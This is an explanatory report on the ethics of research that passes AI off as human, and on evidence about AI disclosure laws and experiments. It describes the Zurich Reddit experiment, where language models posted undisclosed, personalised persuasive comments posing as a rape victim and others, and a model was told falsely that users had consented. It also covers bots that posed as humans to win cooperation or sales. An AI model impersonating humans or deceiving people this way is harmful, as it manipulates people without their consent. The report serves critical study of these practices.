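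A researcher might argue that half an hour with an undisclosed chatbot adds nothing to the risks of daily life, because people already meet such chatbots online. The definition of minimal risk gives this argument some support. But taken at face value, the argument would let scientists pass off programs as people more freely the more often companies and fraudsters do it. The comparison also has to be between harms of the same size. Discovering that a customer-service agent was a program is common and trivial, so it is a poor guide to how it feels to discover the same about someone who seemed to care.

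Ethics boards could settle some questions about deception with evidence from a small pilot study. Researchers could ask participants how they feel right after the debriefing and again a week later, and whether they would have agreed to take part had they known who was human and who was AI. If almost none of them minded, that would support approval much more strongly than a guess about how a reasonable person would react.

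Ethics boards approve some personal deceptions. The board that reviewed *Who are you?* let the researchers hide an AI's involvement until the debriefing, even though the AI was imitating a man the participants had known for years. This was probably easier to accept because the participants knew that someone would be impersonating their friend, and because the game did not invite them to confide in the impostor.

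### Telling participants afterwards

Researchers have a practical reason to delay the debriefing, because students who learn that their chat partner was a program can warn later participants. Kleinert and colleagues debriefed participants by email two weeks after they had finished collecting data. The APA's code does not govern research in Germany, but this would have missed its deadline, which is the end of data collection. A separate clause allows psychologists to delay information about a study for scientific or humane reasons, provided that they take steps to reduce the risk of harm.

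The Canadian policy is more flexible about long projects and allows researchers to debrief everyone at the end. Under the policy, this should happen while participants can still withdraw their data, before the researchers remove names or merge the records. Recording no names protects participants' privacy and helps a study qualify for the American exemption, but it also prevents researchers from finding a participant's data later to delete it.

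Online researchers can avoid the conflict by debriefing participants on the final screen and asking permission to keep their data before removing any identifying code. Pafla and colleagues did roughly this when they explained their mislabelled AI answers and asked participants to confirm their consent. An email two weeks later works less well because some people will never open it and so won't learn that they were deceived.

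Withdrawal is harder to handle in group studies. If one member of a team withdraws their part of a recorded video call, the others' remarks may make no sense without it. The APA lets psychologists who use deception obtain consent for recordings during the debriefing, so the researchers could lose the whole session if one person refuses. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when two real players have responded to each other's moves.

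Withdrawal can also bias a result, just as dropping participants who fail a suspicion check can. People who resent a false "human" label have a reason to remove their data that people given a true "bot" label don't have. The Canadian policy lets a board refuse withdrawal if the researchers demonstrate that it would invalidate the findings. A less drastic option is to offer everyone the same choice in the same words and publish the number who withdrew from each condition, so readers can judge whether the losses matter.

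A board may even let researchers skip the debriefing if learning the truth would harm participants more than staying deceived. Canadian boards must consider the risks of the debriefing itself. However, someone who never learns of the deception can't object to it, ask questions or withdraw, so under the policy boards should look harder at studies that have neither prior consent nor a debriefing. The exception might seem to suit a lonely participant who was comforted by a program, but if participants cannot safely hear the truth, that is also a sign that the study's risk was more than minimal.

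### Agreeing in advance to be misled

Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, obtains part of their consent in advance. Its participant page, *What are deception studies?*, gives as its first example a person who believes they are talking to another participant but is talking to an AI bot. Researchers may invite only people who have already said they are comfortable with deception studies. These people can't tell which of their later studies involve deception, and researchers must explain the true purpose at the end.

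This screening happens before anyone sees a label, so the comparison between labels stays fair. But the results apply only to people who don't mind being deceived. These people may react less strongly than others to learning that a confidant was a program, which makes them a poor group for testing whether such a study is upsetting.

Ticking a box on a platform may not satisfy the American exemption. The regulation requires people to authorise deception by agreeing to take part in research after learning that they will be misled. Someone who ticks the box agrees to receive invitations to deceptive studies, but has not obviously agreed to be misled in a particular one, so repeating the warning on the consent form would be safer.

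Repeating the warning gives participants a reason to doubt the label. Suppose it raised the share of sceptics in the invented cooperation experiment from 50% to 70%. If the sceptics treated their partner as a bot, the difference between the labels would fall from 10 points to 6, and the researchers would need nearly three times as many participants to detect it. The warning could be milder, as in the restaurant example, where the committee let researchers tell customers only that some aspects of the research would be revealed later. This wording gives people less reason to examine their partner for signs of a machine.

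Prolific allows researchers to promise bonuses that may not be real if the study design requires it. An ethics board could approve this if the study is harmless, but most economists would not.

### Why economists are stricter

Economists want to protect other researchers' experiments as well as the participants. They pay participants according to their choices so that those choices reveal what people prefer, which works only if participants believe what the experimenter tells them about how the pay is decided. A participant who suspects that the "other person" is a program may stop caring how much it earns, and the experimenter would then mistake that suspicion for selfishness.

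A researcher who deceives participants gets the whole benefit of a cleaner experiment, while any loss of trust harms everyone who later recruits from the same subject pool. Ethics boards are badly placed to prevent this because, under the Common Rule, they weigh a study's benefits against the risks to its own participants, and other researchers' spoiled data does not count as such a risk. Many economics laboratories therefore forbid deception, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not publish studies that use it. The evidence that deceived participants behave differently in later games is weak, so these rules are partly a precaution.

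Economists disagree about where deception begins. In 2022 Gary Charness, Anya Samek and Jeroen van de Ven published a large survey of experimental economists and students about practices that mislead people without an explicit lie. There was general agreement that giving false information is outside the norm, but opinions on omissions and ambiguous wording varied widely. Respondents tended to weigh drawbacks against benefits, so a doubtful practice might be acceptable if the topic was important and there was no other way to collect the data.

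This leaves the status of some human-AI experiments uncertain. Calling a program "another participant" is clearly not allowed. Calling it "an opponent" is literally true, but in an economics laboratory it would probably count as deception by Ortmann and Hertwig's standard, because people there expect to play one another. Ferraz and Houf's use of the same word is easier to defend, because their sessions were online and did not depend on anyone assuming that the opponent was human.

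The survey also found that few students knew their institution had a no-deception policy. A policy can't directly reassure participants who don't know about it. It could still preserve trust by sparing them bad experiences, but that benefit is smaller where psychologists recruit the same students. It may be smaller still online, since most of the workers Rahwan and colleagues questioned had already encountered deception.

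### Experiments on people who had not volunteered

Researchers at the University of Zurich went further than laboratory deception by experimenting on people who did not know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used language models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted the comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

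Some of these comments claimed personal histories, with different accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some of the comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts and tailor the argument to them. The instructions to one model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

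A faculty ethics commission had reviewed the plan. According to the university, it called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, but the commission's advice was not binding. The moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, said the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the commission. American boards must have procedures to ensure that researchers get approval before making such changes, except to remove an immediate danger.

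The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that the public needs to know how persuasive such systems are before malicious people use them. They also considered the risks minimal. The moderators objected that people had come to the forum to debate other people and had not agreed to be experimented on. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum without showing AI comments to the forum's users.

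OpenAI's approach shows that an alternative existed, but it does not quite replace the experiment. Its evaluators judged how persuasive an argument seemed, whereas a delta shows that someone who held an opinion has reconsidered it. The researchers could have come closer by recruiting volunteers who held the opinions and telling them that some replies might come from an AI. This would have made the study somewhat less realistic. Their case depends on whether it would also have made the study impracticable, and they would have had to argue that before a board that could refuse.

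Their case on risk is weaker. A false account of rape can distress a rape survivor who reads it, whether or not it is persuasive, and researchers who check each comment in advance cannot know who will see it. The experiment could not have used the American exemption, because nobody agreed to take part. The Canadian policy permits research without prior consent, such as studies of whether people return a dropped wallet, but only with minimal risk and, where possible, a debriefing. Under the same policy, researchers doing health research on whole communities should also involve the community before collecting data. Contacting the moderators first would have been the natural equivalent on a forum.

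Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. The faculty's ethics commission planned a stricter review process in which researchers would coordinate with online communities before an experiment.

The other well-known case involved Koko, a non-profit that runs an online service where people give one another emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received support with the help of GPT-3. The model drafted replies, which volunteers could edit before sending. Recipients rated these messages more highly than ones volunteers wrote alone, and the volunteers responded in half the time. But Morris added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work", and Koko withdrew the feature.

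Critics took this to mean that Koko had tested an AI on distressed people without their knowledge. No ethics board had reviewed the test, and Morris maintained that the law did not require informed consent for it. He also said readers had misunderstood him, because the volunteers chose whether to use the drafts and the messages carried a notice that a bot had helped write them. If so, the messages made no false claim about who wrote them, although his remark about what happened "once people learned" suggests that some recipients had missed the notice or had not understood it.

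The case is poor evidence about how people respond to AI, because Morris announced the results in a few posts, without the details needed to tell whether the two sets of messages went to similar people. It is better evidence of which research the rules cover. The Common Rule applies to research with a federal connection, so a private organisation that tests a feature on its own users often has no ethics board to consult. A university researcher with federal funding would have had difficulty showing that hiding an AI from people in distress posed no more than minimal risk, as the rules would have required.

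### Providers' terms and the EU's AI Act

Researchers with a board's approval may still need permission from the company that supplies the model. In 2024, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from representing its models' output as human-generated, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibited using its models to convince someone that they were communicating with a person when they were not. Both clauses cover an AI partner presented as human. Running a downloadable model locally does not necessarily avoid the problem, since Meta attached a similar condition to its Llama models. Companies revise these terms often, so researchers need to check the version in force when their study runs and ask for written permission if it forbids what their board has approved.

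Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act may also apply. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A university that builds its own chatbot for an experiment could count as a provider. Two exclusions for research then determine whether it may present the chatbot as a person.

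Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". A chatbot that exists only for one experiment seems to fit. If it runs on a commercial model, that model does not qualify, because it was developed for general use. The more natural reading is that the exclusion still covers the chatbot, because the duty to disclose applies to the system people interact with and not the model inside it, but the wording is open to dispute. A researcher who simply copies messages between a participant and a consumer chatbot could not rely on this exclusion, but is probably not the chatbot's provider and so may have no duty under Article 50(1).

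Article 2(8) is less helpful to researchers. It excludes research, testing and development activity "regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service. An experiment on whether people cooperate less with machines is arguably about people, and it often uses a model already on the market. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Researchers who post undisclosed AI comments on a public forum would therefore struggle to rely on it, and would have to argue that Article 2(6) covers their system.

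Neither exclusion removes the need for ethical review or compliance with data protection law. Article 50(1) applies only to AI systems, so it does not cover a Wizard-of-Oz study in which a person types the replies.

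## What the evidence says about rules requiring AI to disclose itself

An ethics board can let researchers present a program as a person, but a growing number of laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Most experiments on labels test a different change from the one these laws make, although such experiments can show whether people reject good help once they know a machine is offering it.

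### What the laws require

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI. It makes an exception where this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (European Commission, *Article 50*). The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed only certain parts of Article 50. The delay covered machine-readable marks on the output of existing generative systems and ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Providers who break the rules risk a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies,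 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The guidelines, which are not binding, interpret the exception narrowly. An average member of the audience must have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI, and it is not enough that people generally know chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not if customers may mistake its replies for a person's.

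Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted 11 US states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Many state rules start from the risk that people will mistake a chatbot for a human. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers trade with consumers, and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025, SB 243) covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with the user. California's governor signed AB 1609, a further law on customer service, on 28 September 2026.

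| Law | Who must comply | When people must get a notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Always, unless the AI is obvious |
| Maine | Anyone using a chatbot in trade with consumers | If a reasonable consumer might think it is human |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person would think it is human, and always for users known to be minors |
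| California AB 1609 | Businesses with annual revenue above $500 million that use customer-service chatbots | If a reasonable person is likely to think it is human |

The newest law, *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026), forbids a large business to represent its chatbot as human, and separately requires a notice where silence would be likely to mislead. An older Californian law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (California Legislature), is much narrower. It applies only to someone who intends to mislead people about a bot's identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so win a sale or a vote.

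All of the laws in the table depend partly on what people would assume if nobody told them anything. Experiments can measure those assumptions, and a company that wants to rely on the EU's exception would need to know them.

### Silence and lies

A disclosure rule changes the response from R(machine, nothing) to R(machine, machine), in the notation used earlier. Many experiments instead compare R(machine, machine) with R(machine, person), where participants are falsely told that the machine is a person. If people who are told nothing already suspect a machine, this comparison overstates the drawbacks of disclosure.

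Suppose a company's chatbot recommends phone contracts, and customers accept 60% of its recommendations if they think it is a person and 40% if they think it is an AI. Everyone who reads a notice saying it is an AI believes the notice, so acceptance with the notice is 40%. An experiment falsely introduces the chatbot as a person, and 90% of customers believe this. Acceptance is then 58% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40). The measured effect of the "AI" label is therefore an 18 percentage point drop in acceptance.

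The effect of a disclosure rule depends on how many customers would have taken the unlabelled chatbot for a person.

| Customers who assume a person when told nothing | Acceptance with no notice | Fall caused by the rule | Fall in the experiment with a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 16 points | 18 points |
| 20% | 44% | 4 points | 18 points |
| 2% | 40.4% | 0.4 points | 18 points |

In the first row, silence misleads almost as many people as the lie does, so the experiment gives a fair estimate of the rule's effect. In the second row, the experiment makes the effect look four and a half times as large as it is.

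The last row is realistic for some chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a persuasion experiment in which some participants saw an AI label before the conversation and a control group did not. Asked afterward whom they had talked with, 98% of the control group and 99% of those who saw the label said an AI chatbot, so the label could hardly have changed what they believed. Some may have worked this out during the conversation, though. The result also may not apply to phone calls or dating sites, where people expect a human.

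The calculation assumes that a notice affects only people who were mistaken. It might also affect people who already knew, by reminding them that they are dealing with an AI or by making the company seem more honest. Researchers therefore need to compare people who see a notice with people who don't, rather than calculate a rule's effect only from how many people are mistaken.

An experiment that compares the truth with a lie is still useful for judging a ban on impersonation, such as the first clause of AB 1609, because without the ban a company could give its chatbot a human name and biography and have it deny being a machine. But the experiment measures the effect of replacing the lie with a notice, and a company that stops lying might say nothing where the law allows it.

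### A cooperation game and a sales call

The best-known evidence that disclosure has a drawback comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). People played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite, so the experiment covered all four combinations of actual and stated identity.

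Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* reports that a bot played 50 rounds against at least 150 people in each of two modes. When it posed as a person, it was better than real people at getting its partners to cooperate. When it played openly as a bot, it was worse than real people, although its strategy would have benefited both sides. In another experiment, the researchers told players that data suggested they would be better off treating the bot as if it were human, but this had no effect.

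The experiment compared players who were told the truth about the bot with players who were lied to, and the bot's advantage disappeared among those told the truth. If players who were told nothing would have suspected a bot anyway, this result would overstate how much a disclosure rule would reduce that advantage.

The bot's behaviour also changed with the label. According to Speech Technology's *The Dilemma of AI Transparency*, its initial strategy assumed cooperation, but it changed strategy when its partner kept defecting. A small initial reluctance among the players could therefore have grown into a large difference over 50 rounds. Something similar might happen with a real adaptive system, so it is reasonable to count this effect as a downside of disclosure, but the final difference does not measure how much people dislike the label itself.

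A field experiment on sales calls used a comparison much closer to the law. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a news release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the customers came from a financial services company, and the researchers varied whether and how the chatbot disclosed itself.

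Chatbots that did not disclose themselves sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers. The result held up when Luo and colleagues checked whether unanswered calls and hang-ups could explain it.

The experiment compared disclosure with silence about whether the caller was a machine. Silence probably misled nearly everyone, because someone who answered a sales call from a fluent voice before 2019 had little reason to suspect a machine. This would put the experiment near the first row of the invented example, where silence has almost the same effect as a lie.

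Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and the effect of disclosure may have changed since then. More people now suspect a machine when they are told nothing, so telling them should make less difference. People may also react differently once they know. A customer in 2019 may have associated "chatbot" with a rigid menu, while a customer today may expect a chatbot to know more than a salesperson does, or may be tired of automated calls. The 80% figure is good evidence that disclosure can have a very large effect on sales, but it is not a usable estimate for a phone call today.

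### Choosing between people and bots

More recent experiments used language models and let participants choose a partner. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 975 people for three studies of a partner-selection game. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and met two "candidates". The selector could keep the points or invest them in one candidate. If the selector invested, the researchers tripled the points to 30 and the candidate chose what share to return. Before deciding, the selector could send both candidates the same question and read their answers.

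The mixed groups had five human selectors, five human candidates, and five bot candidates running on GPT-4o. The combinations of players changed from round to round, so selectors could learn what candidates were like in general but could not build a relationship with any one of them.

In Study 1, nobody told the participants that bots might be present. In Study 2, everyone learned that some candidates could be bots, but only half of the groups saw icons showing which ones.

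| | Human candidates | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, identities hidden: points returned, out of 30 | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Study 1, identities hidden: return that selectors expected | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Study 1, identities hidden: how often selectors chose them | 45% | 41% |
| Study 2, identities shown: chosen in the first two rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Study 2, identities shown: chosen in the second half | 39% | 54% |

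The hidden bots were much more generous than the people, and their messages were about two and a half times as long. A selector who always picked the candidate with the longer reply would have chosen the most profitable option in about 76% of rounds. Selectors actually made the best choice only 57% of the time, compared with 68% in groups without bots.

Selectors did badly because they misjudged both kinds of partner. When a bot returned a lot, they came to expect more from everyone, and when a person returned little, they expected less from everyone. An earlier conference paper on the first two studies, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, shows that selectors began with fairly accurate expectations of the human candidates, but by the last round expected 13.7 points from human candidates who returned 9.7.

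At first, the icons made selectors less likely to choose bots. Even in the first two rounds, selectors expected slightly more from bots than from people, though the difference could be due to chance, so they did not seem to be avoiding bots because they expected them to be mean. As selectors learned how bots and people behaved, they began to favour bots. Both the early avoidance and the later preference only just reached statistical significance, with only 15 groups per condition, but the same pattern appeared over 18 rounds in Study 3, which strengthens the evidence.

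Study 2 comes closest to testing a disclosure rule because it compares true labels with no labels, without lying to participants about identity. It differs from most real situations in two ways. Participants who saw no icons had still read that bots might be present, which would have made them more suspicious than people who had read nothing. The icons also marked humans as well as bots, which resembles a world where every company obeys the rule and people can trust that an unlabelled partner is human.

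The bots became popular because they were generous, and Jiang and colleagues found that five other leading models behaved much as GPT-4o did under the same instructions. But a company could instruct its bots to promise a lot and return little, and labels would then presumably teach selectors to avoid them. Disclosure helps selectors whether the bots are generous or not, because it lets them link each outcome to the kind of partner that caused it.

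### What short experiments leave out

#### Learning from repeated encounters

The two cooperation studies differ on whether people get over their initial dislike of a disclosed bot. Players in the older experiment did not in 50 rounds, while selectors in the newer one did within ten.

The difference may come from the games. Selectors see how much both candidates would have returned and earn more by choosing the generous one, so once they learn that bots are generous, they have a selfish reason to pick bots. In the repeated cooperation game, a player who learns that a bot is cooperative might also try to exploit it. The apparent persistent distrust could partly be a willingness to treat a machine worse than a person. The six years between the studies could also explain the difference, since people had become more used to AI.

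Experience with AI outside the laboratory doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of disclosure. In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players treated ChatGPT less cooperatively only when they knew it was deciding. This drop was not significantly smaller among people who had used ChatGPT before, though the experiment gave them no feedback to learn from.

#### Finding out later

A company that doesn't disclose its use of AI keeps its advantage only while customers are unaware of the AI. Some will find out, perhaps from a news report or an odd reply, and may then cancel a contract or distrust the company's human staff. An experiment that ends with the first purchase doesn't measure these later effects.

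There is little evidence on how people react when they discover late that they have been dealing with an AI. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, people felt less heard when they learned that an AI had written a comforting message, but the experiment covered only a few minutes. To measure the longer-term effect, researchers could tell some customers about the AI at the start, others after a week and the rest at the end of the study, then compare complaints, cancellations and repeat purchases. Without such a measurement, a short experiment will tend to overstate what a company gains by not disclosing its AI.

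#### Trust in people who carry no label

Undisclosed bots can change how people see each other. In the partner-selection game, generous bots made selectors too optimistic about humans. In Study 3, selectors who saw no icons increasingly kept their points instead of investing them, and those with the least accurate expectations were more likely to do so. Dishonest bots could make people too pessimistic about humans, and honest humans could lose partners as a result.

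If companies reliably obeyed a disclosure rule, the absence of a label would be evidence that a partner is human. This could help human workers, because many people now doubt that a human partner is human even when an experimenter truthfully says so. If only some companies obey, an unlabelled bot may become more convincing than it would be with no rule. None of the three experiments varied how many bots carried labels, so they do not show how much compliance a rule needs before it does more good than harm.

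Disclosure may also make people less cooperative with each other afterwards. Harrell and Traeger found that people cooperated less with a real person after playing with a program labelled a bot than after playing with one labelled a human. The study compared a true label with a false one, so adding a notice where there was none could have a smaller effect.

#### The wording of the notice

Article 50 leaves the wording of the disclosure open. The European Commission suggests phrases such as "You are interacting with an AI system" and rejects generic references to an "assistant", bare statements that a system uses language models, and notices that appear only in the terms and conditions. These judgements are sensible, but companies still have a lot of freedom, and wording can matter more than the fact of disclosure. In the auction run by Ferraz and Houf, the words "an AI" had no detectable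 effect on prices, while a description of an AI trained to play optimally lowered them.

A notice can also disclose what the AI is for. Another group in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* learned before the conversation that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and this made it less persuasive. Participants were less likely to remember this notice (79%) than the plain AI label (98%), but it gave them information they could use, whereas they already knew they were talking to an AI. A law that requires only the plain label may therefore do little to protect people from a persuasive chatbot that they already recognise as a machine.

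Some laws also require repeated disclosure. SB 243 requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists five states that require three-hour reminders for users of all ages. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. The experiments described here do not test these intervals. The Commission recommends reminders where people may become emotionally attached to a chatbot, but it also warns that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning users to different intervals and later asking them what they remember and how attached they feel.

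### Does a lost sale or a lost partner count against the rule?

Even with perfect evidence about these effects, people would still disagree about the ethics. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which society gains transparency but loses cooperation. *Human-Machine Interactions*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the example of a help desk that might solve problems faster if its bots could pass as people. The researchers conclude that society will have to decide when transparency is required and when efficiency should come first.

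This argument is strongest where the person who is misled also benefits. A customer who distrusts a competent bot and waits an hour for a human loses that hour because of a prejudice. Experiments by Kleinert and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues suggest that some people would feel closer to a partner, or better understood, if they did not know a machine had written the words. With a disclosure notice, they lose this benefit and may get nothing they wanted in return.

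Others hold that people should be told whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the cooperation experiment by calling for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. On this view, gains that depend on misleading people are not a reason to allow it. A shop that has to stop selling polyester as silk will sell fewer shirts, but few people would see the lost sales as an argument against honest labels.

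Help desk customers may want to know whether a person is listening to their troubles, or whether anyone will take responsibility for a mistake. They can judge for themselves how much these things matter only if they know they are talking to an AI. A defender of efficiency can reply that a correct answer is equally useful whoever gives it, whereas silk and polyester are different to wear, but this assumes that customers care only about the answer.

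In the invented phone-contract example, the rule lowers acceptance only among customers who had been wrong about who was advising them, so the more customers it corrects, the more sales fall. The case for a right to know is also strongest when most customers are mistaken. A large fall in sales therefore cannot show by itself that a rule is bad, because we would also expect a large fall if many customers had been deceived about something they cared about.

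Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest asking people in advance for general permission to deceive them about bots, since asking before each conversation would reveal the deception. This would respect the wishes of people who don't mind being deceived, but it would also remind them that any partner might be a machine, which could remove much of the benefit of deceiving them. Virginia Dignum, who leads a research group on social and ethical AI at Umeå University, told Scientific American that people should have the option to find out after an interaction, though she added that she just wants an answer when she calls customer service with a simple question.

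People who want to weigh the harms and benefits of disclosure rules need to know whether disclosure leaves users worse off, and a drop in a company's sales does not show this. A customer who turns down a loan after learning that a bot is selling it may have lost a good deal or avoided a bad one. For people who believe users have a right to know, no effect on sales could justify hiding the AI, but experiments can still show which disclosures users notice and understand.

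### How to test a disclosure rule

An experiment to evaluate a disclosure rule should compare the notice the law requires with what companies would do without the law, which for most current chatbots is to give no notice. If the law also bans impersonation, researchers can add a group that talks to a chatbot with a false human identity. They should show the notice when and how the law prescribes, and ask people in the no-notice group how likely they think it is that their partner is human. Without those answers, nobody can apply the result to a setting where more or fewer people mistake the chatbot for a human.

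Such an experiment will often have to be large. In the invented example where 20% of customers were mistaken, the rule lowered acceptance by 4 points, while the lie lowered it by 18. Detecting the smaller effect as reliably takes about 20 times as many participants. An experiment with a lie doesn't measure the rule's effect, though researchers may be tempted to use one because it gives a clearer result.

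Studies of disclosure also need to measure whether people make better decisions. According to the Commission, Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying too much on AI and trust it as much as it deserves. Suppose half of a chatbot's advice is good and half is bad. Without a notice, people follow 60% of both kinds. With a notice, they follow 55% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. The share of advice they follow falls from 60% to 42.5%, which a study of persuasion or sales would count as a harm. But they make the right decision 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, because they reject much more of the bad advice. A study in which the AI always gives good advice can't detect this benefit, since every refusal counts as a mistake.

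Participants should resemble the people the chatbot serves. Online volunteers who take part in many studies may recognise an AI more quickly than others, while the Commission's guidelines say that children, elderly people and people with disabilities may find it harder. An effect that is small on average among experienced volunteers could be large among people who have never used a chatbot.

To find out how a disclosure rule affects trust between humans, researchers would have to assign whole groups to it rather than individuals. If only some members of an online marketplace saw labels, they would still trade with members who didn't, so a change in how one set of members treated human sellers would affect the other. Researchers could adapt the partner-selection experiments, which used groups of 15. Future versions could add groups where only some bots are labeled, run for several weeks, and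 include bots that are less trustworthy than people.

A field experiment like the one on sales calls is now hard to run in the EU. The Act's research exclusion would not cover a chatbot that also sells loans to real customers, so the company could not choose a random half of them and not tell them the chatbot was an AI, unless that was already obvious.

The laws could also provide evidence. A company that used an unlabelled chatbot in many countries could compare its European customers before and after August 2026, and use customers elsewhere to account for other changes. This would work only if the company did not change the chatbot at the same time. AB 1609 seems to allow a similar comparison between businesses just above and just below $500 million in revenue. However, it also requires the larger businesses to try to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes if they ask for one,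 or to offer them an appointment. If customers became happier or bought less, researchers would struggle to tell whether the notice or the easier access to a person was the cause.
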